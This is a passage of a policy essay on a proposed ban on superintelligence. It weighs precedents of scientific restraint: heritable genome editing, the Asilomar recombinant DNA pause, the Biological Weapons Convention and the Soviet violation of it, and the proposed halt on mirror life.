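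The usual reply is that an unregulated race would concentrate power too. Guterres told the General Assembly that power was already passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals". If one of those companies built a superintelligence that obeyed it, a few executives could end up with more power than any treaty council, without anyone having agreed to it. The members of a council would at least have opposed interests and watch each other closely. This reply is persuasive against a race, but it doesn't answer Ball's objection to the last stage of the ban, when the council or another group of governments might own a superintelligence instead of forbidding it.

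Governments could reduce that danger by separating the power to forbid superintelligence from the power to build it. The council would enforce the limits but could not lift them or run its own project. Lifting them would take a wider vote, for example by most of the world's countries and by the public in those that host the work. The United States and China would be giving up the most valuable privilege the draft offers them, and that privilege may be their main reason to join.

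## Have societies made a decision like this before?

Scientists and governments have several times agreed not to make something they could already make or expected to be able to make soon. Biology has the clearest examples, because the people involved wrote down what they were giving up and why. The records on heritable genome editing, recombinant DNA, biological weapons and mirror life show what people ruled out, what conditions would let them resume, who would judge whether those conditions were met, how anyone checked compliance, and what happened.

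### Heritable genome editing

Gene editing means changing chosen stretches of DNA in a living cell. CRISPR, a technique that spread through laboratories after 2012, made it cheap and fairly accurate. Changes to a patient's blood cells aren't inherited, but a child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations.

In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted a summit on human gene editing in Washington. The twelve organisers published their conclusions as the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). They wrote that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Laboratories could go on editing embryos for research as long as nobody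 used one to start a pregnancy.

The 2015 organisers set conditions very close to the pair in the 2025 Statement, but they asked for consensus in society rather than among scientists. They asked for it separately for each proposed use, so a country could accept gene edits that prevent Huntington's disease and refuse edits for height. They wanted people to revisit the question regularly, but they named nobody to judge whether either condition was met and had no power to enforce them.

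The restraint lasted less than three years. In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), his team forged an ethical review certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Two of the women became pregnant and gave birth to three babies in total. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none alerted the public.

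A Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It had to convict him of practising medicine illegally, because the Chinese guidelines that forbade his experiment carried no specific criminal penalty. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) describes how quickly lawmakers changed the law. China added an article on research with human genes and embryos to its Civil Code in May 2020, and that December it made implanting an edited embryo a crime. A 2020 survey of 96 countries found that 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it.

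While the law became stricter, the summits' organisers asked for less from the public:

| Document | Evidence required | The public's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit | Safety and efficacy issues resolved | Broad societal consensus on the proposed use |
| 2018 summit | Risks addressed, a compelling medical need and no reasonable alternative | "Attention to societal effects" |
| 2023 summit | Reasonable standards of safety and efficacy | Legal approval, with public discussion continuing |
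| Chinese ethical guidelines, 2024 | Safety and effectiveness issues resolved | Broad social consensus |

The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned He Jiankui's experiment but also said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. The organisers expected public acceptance to vary by country. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) still called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time", but societal consensus was no longer among the minimum conditions for using it.

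One defence of the change is that people can check whether a law has passed, but not whether a whole society agrees. But a legislature can approve something that half the country opposes. In 2019, a group of scientists including Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of CRISPR's inventors, proposed a compromise in *Nature*. They wanted a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and found broad agreement among its own people. A government could meet these conditions, but they don't require the agreement of people in other countries.

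By 2026 the scientific condition looked closer to being met. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reported two studies that edited human embryos with base editing, a newer method that can change a single letter of DNA. Scientists still saw significant obstacles to using it safely. Investors have become interested too. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* named three start-ups that had considered editing embryos for use in pregnancies. One of them closed in March, and its co-founder Cathy Tie then started another, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) described Origin testing its gene-editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos.

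Creating a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in the United States because of a clause in the annual spending laws that stops the drug regulator from considering any application. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it. Three gene- and cell-therapy organisations want a firmer ban and have called for a worldwide moratorium, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*.

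There have also been attempts to involve the public again. The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, an academic network, ran the fourth summit in Boston in May 2025 instead of the academies. In *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), the summit's organisers urged people to stop putting science and technology first. Scientific presentations were in the minority, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns*. The centre, which campaigns against heritable editing, welcomed this.

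South Africa has gone furthest towards asking its own people about heritable genome editing. Its 2024 research guidelines were more encouraging about the practice than other countries' had been. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that the national ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A national dialogue in October 2026 began a wider consultation on when, if ever, to allow it.

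### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off.

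In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The pause was voluntary and was to last until researchers had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the organisms from spreading. By Berg's account, everyone observed it.

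About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the scientists it funded, who could lose their grants for breaking them. The feared hazards did not appear, and the agency began to relax the rules within a few years. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

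Most of the scientists who judged whether the work was safe enough to resume wanted to do it themselves. Journalists attended, but the public had no vote, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but *A Reset for Bioethics* criticises this kind of narrowness.

The public had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, most of whom knew little about the subject. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some additional safeguards, and the council agreed. This is modest evidence that ordinary people can weigh a technical risk without simply refusing it. But the stakes were lower than human survival, since the experts who briefed the board disagreed about the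 risk of a laboratory accident.

Asilomar was closer to pacing research than to prohibiting it. The scientists who stopped always intended to start again, and they had to wait only months. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later decided that even this short pause was a mistake.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members may not develop, make or keep germs and toxins for hostile use. The ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it, although a country can leave on three months' notice if it says its supreme interests are in danger.

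The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons. Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, when his advisers considered the weapons unreliable in battle and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Checking would have been hard anyway, because the treaty lets members grow dangerous microbes to develop vaccines, and a vaccine laboratory often differs from a weapons laboratory mainly in what its staff intend to do.

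The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In about 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug business and worked alongside military laboratories. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

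Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to end the American programme, found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. He and his colleagues could not investigate in the city until 1992, when they found that the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. By then a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the Soviet programme, and Boris Yeltsin had admitted that it existed. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later defected, said he had believed the Americans were secretly breaking the treaty too, and without inspections nobody could show him that he was wrong.

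In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention that governments had spent years negotiating, and the convention still has no inspectorate. Its members have been discussing compliance again in a working group since 2022. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that any new measures must also cover threats that AI makes possible and threats to farming and equipment.

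Opponents of an AI treaty can fairly cite the Soviet biological weapons programme, because a great power cheated on a large scale for nearly two decades. But the Biological Weapons Convention relied on good faith, whereas proposed AI treaties would have inspectors count chips and measure training compute. The comparison is much more damaging to a ban on AI research, because inspectors would have to tell banned research from permitted work in ordinary offices, a problem that biological weapons also pose. The convention still had some value. Britain and the United States had given up their programmes, and no government today openly claims a right to biological weapons.

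### Mirror life

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves. Living things build nearly all their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions throughout. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror molecules for decades, and some are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

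The same property could make a mirror bacterium dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by shape, and so do the viruses that kill bacteria in nature. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* and in a 299-page technical report that mirror bacteria might escape both and infect people, animals and plants. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the risk. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

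The scientists asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Like the 2025 Statement, their request puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. The scientists didn't ask for a public vote or say who should judge the evidence, but they wanted funders to refuse to fund such work. They also wanted research on mirror molecules to continue.

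The proposals have since become more specific. KZ24 News, a Russian-language site, reported that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that mirror cells could spread past natural barriers in some scenarios. In July RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a strategy to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and experts met in Singapore in September. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could also screen orders for mirror components. Most of the work of turning these recommendations into rules has yet to be done.

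Scientists aren't certain how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. British government advisers pointed out that a mirror bacterium's shape might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes some scientists as pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions.

*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported wide agreement against building mirror life but found that preventing it was proving difficult. Part of the difficulty is deciding which research to ban. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine a cell uses to build proteins, would help chemists make mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell, and researchers disagree about whether to ban it. People who want to ban superintelligence face the same difficulty with automated AI research, which is useful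 in itself but also leads towards superintelligence.

### What made restraint easier

| Case | What people ruled out | What would end the restraint | Who would judge | How anyone checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Safety and broad societal consensus | Nobody named | National rules and ethics committees | Three births, then stricter laws |
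| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Better knowledge of the hazards, or containment | Scientists, then their main funder | Trust, then conditions on grants | Work resumed under rules |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Developing, making or keeping them | Nothing | Nobody | Complaints to the Security Council | A secret Soviet programme |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Mirror organisms | Compelling evidence of safety | Nobody named | No system yet | Nobody can build one yet |

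The recombinant DNA pause worked best, partly because little money depended on the experiments. Genentech, the first well-known company to use the method, was not founded until 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that such a meeting would be much harder once corporate scientists dominated a field. Demand for heritable editing has also been weak, because many couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by testing their embryos. A pause on superintelligence would not have this advantage, because some of the world's richest companies want to build it.

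The early recombinant DNA researchers also belonged to a small community. They knew one another, published their results and mostly depended on public grants, so a colleague's disapproval or a funder's refusal could end a career. AI research involves far more people, but only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. In that respect AI is easier to control than embryo editing, which a small team could do in an ordinary fertility clinic. This would make a prohibition on superintelligence easier to enforce for as long as the work needs enormous data centres.

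Violations are also easier to detect when their results are visible. He Jiankui announced what he had done because he wanted credit, and doctors could examine the children. The Soviet programme stayed hidden for so long because its managers wanted no publicity and kept its products in closed plants. A company might boast about superintelligence, but a government that built one for military use would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

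More important, the world could learn from He Jiankui's violation. It put two families at risk, and China changed its criminal law about two years later. Legislators who waited for the first violation of a ban on superintelligence might not get a chance to respond. Researchers can also study edited embryos in a dish, so evidence about safety can build up while using them to start a pregnancy remains prohibited. AI researchers can study weaker systems, but these resemble a superintelligence less closely than an edited embryo in a dish resembles one in a womb.

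Mirror life is the case most like superintelligence in that a single release could be irreversible. But fear alone may not be enough to stop people from building superintelligence. A mirror bacterium would threaten its makers' own country and offer them little that mirror molecules could not, while people who build superintelligence hope to control it and expect enormous wealth or power if they succeed.

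### The trouble with picking cases

People tend to forget when restraint works, because nothing happens. Suppose societies have tried to hold back 100 technologies and succeeded with half of them. If people remember 10% of the successes and 80% of the failures, they will recall 5 successes and 40 failures and conclude that restraint works about 11% of the time.

The opposite mistake is to count every technology that nobody built as a success of deliberate restraint. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has compiled examples of technologies that people slowed or avoided, including human cloning. No birth of a cloned person has been confirmed since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Laws and condemnation may have prevented it, or perhaps hardly anyone wanted a clone badly enough to risk the miscarriages and deformities.

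Someone with a conclusion in mind can usually find a case to fit it, and sometimes one technology, such as nuclear weapons, can support both optimists and pessimists. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused and an arms race followed. Yet most countries stayed out of that race. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them now.

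The biological cases aren't independent of one another either. Berg and David Baltimore helped organise Asilomar and later sat on the 2015 summit's committee, which mentioned recombinant DNA in its statement as an earlier success. Biologists discussed mirror life at an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025. These cases partly reflect one profession's unusual tradition of meeting to discuss the dangers of its own work.

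Four cases would be too few to show that such decisions usually succeed, even if the cases were independent and all four had succeeded. If each attempt had a 53% chance of failing, all four would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.47⁴), so four successes could not rule out a failure rate above one half. The actual record is worse, with one clear success, one partial success, one serious failure and one untested case.

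So we can't estimate from these cases how likely a prohibition on superintelligence is to hold. They do show that people sometimes hold back a technology they could develop, and that countries sometimes break treaties they have signed. They are more useful for finding weak points in a proposal. He Jiankui got past an ethics check by forging a certificate. The Soviet government relied on the absence of inspectors. Nobody had the job of finding out whether there was a societal consensus on heritable editing, and the demand for one disappeared from the summits' statements within three years.
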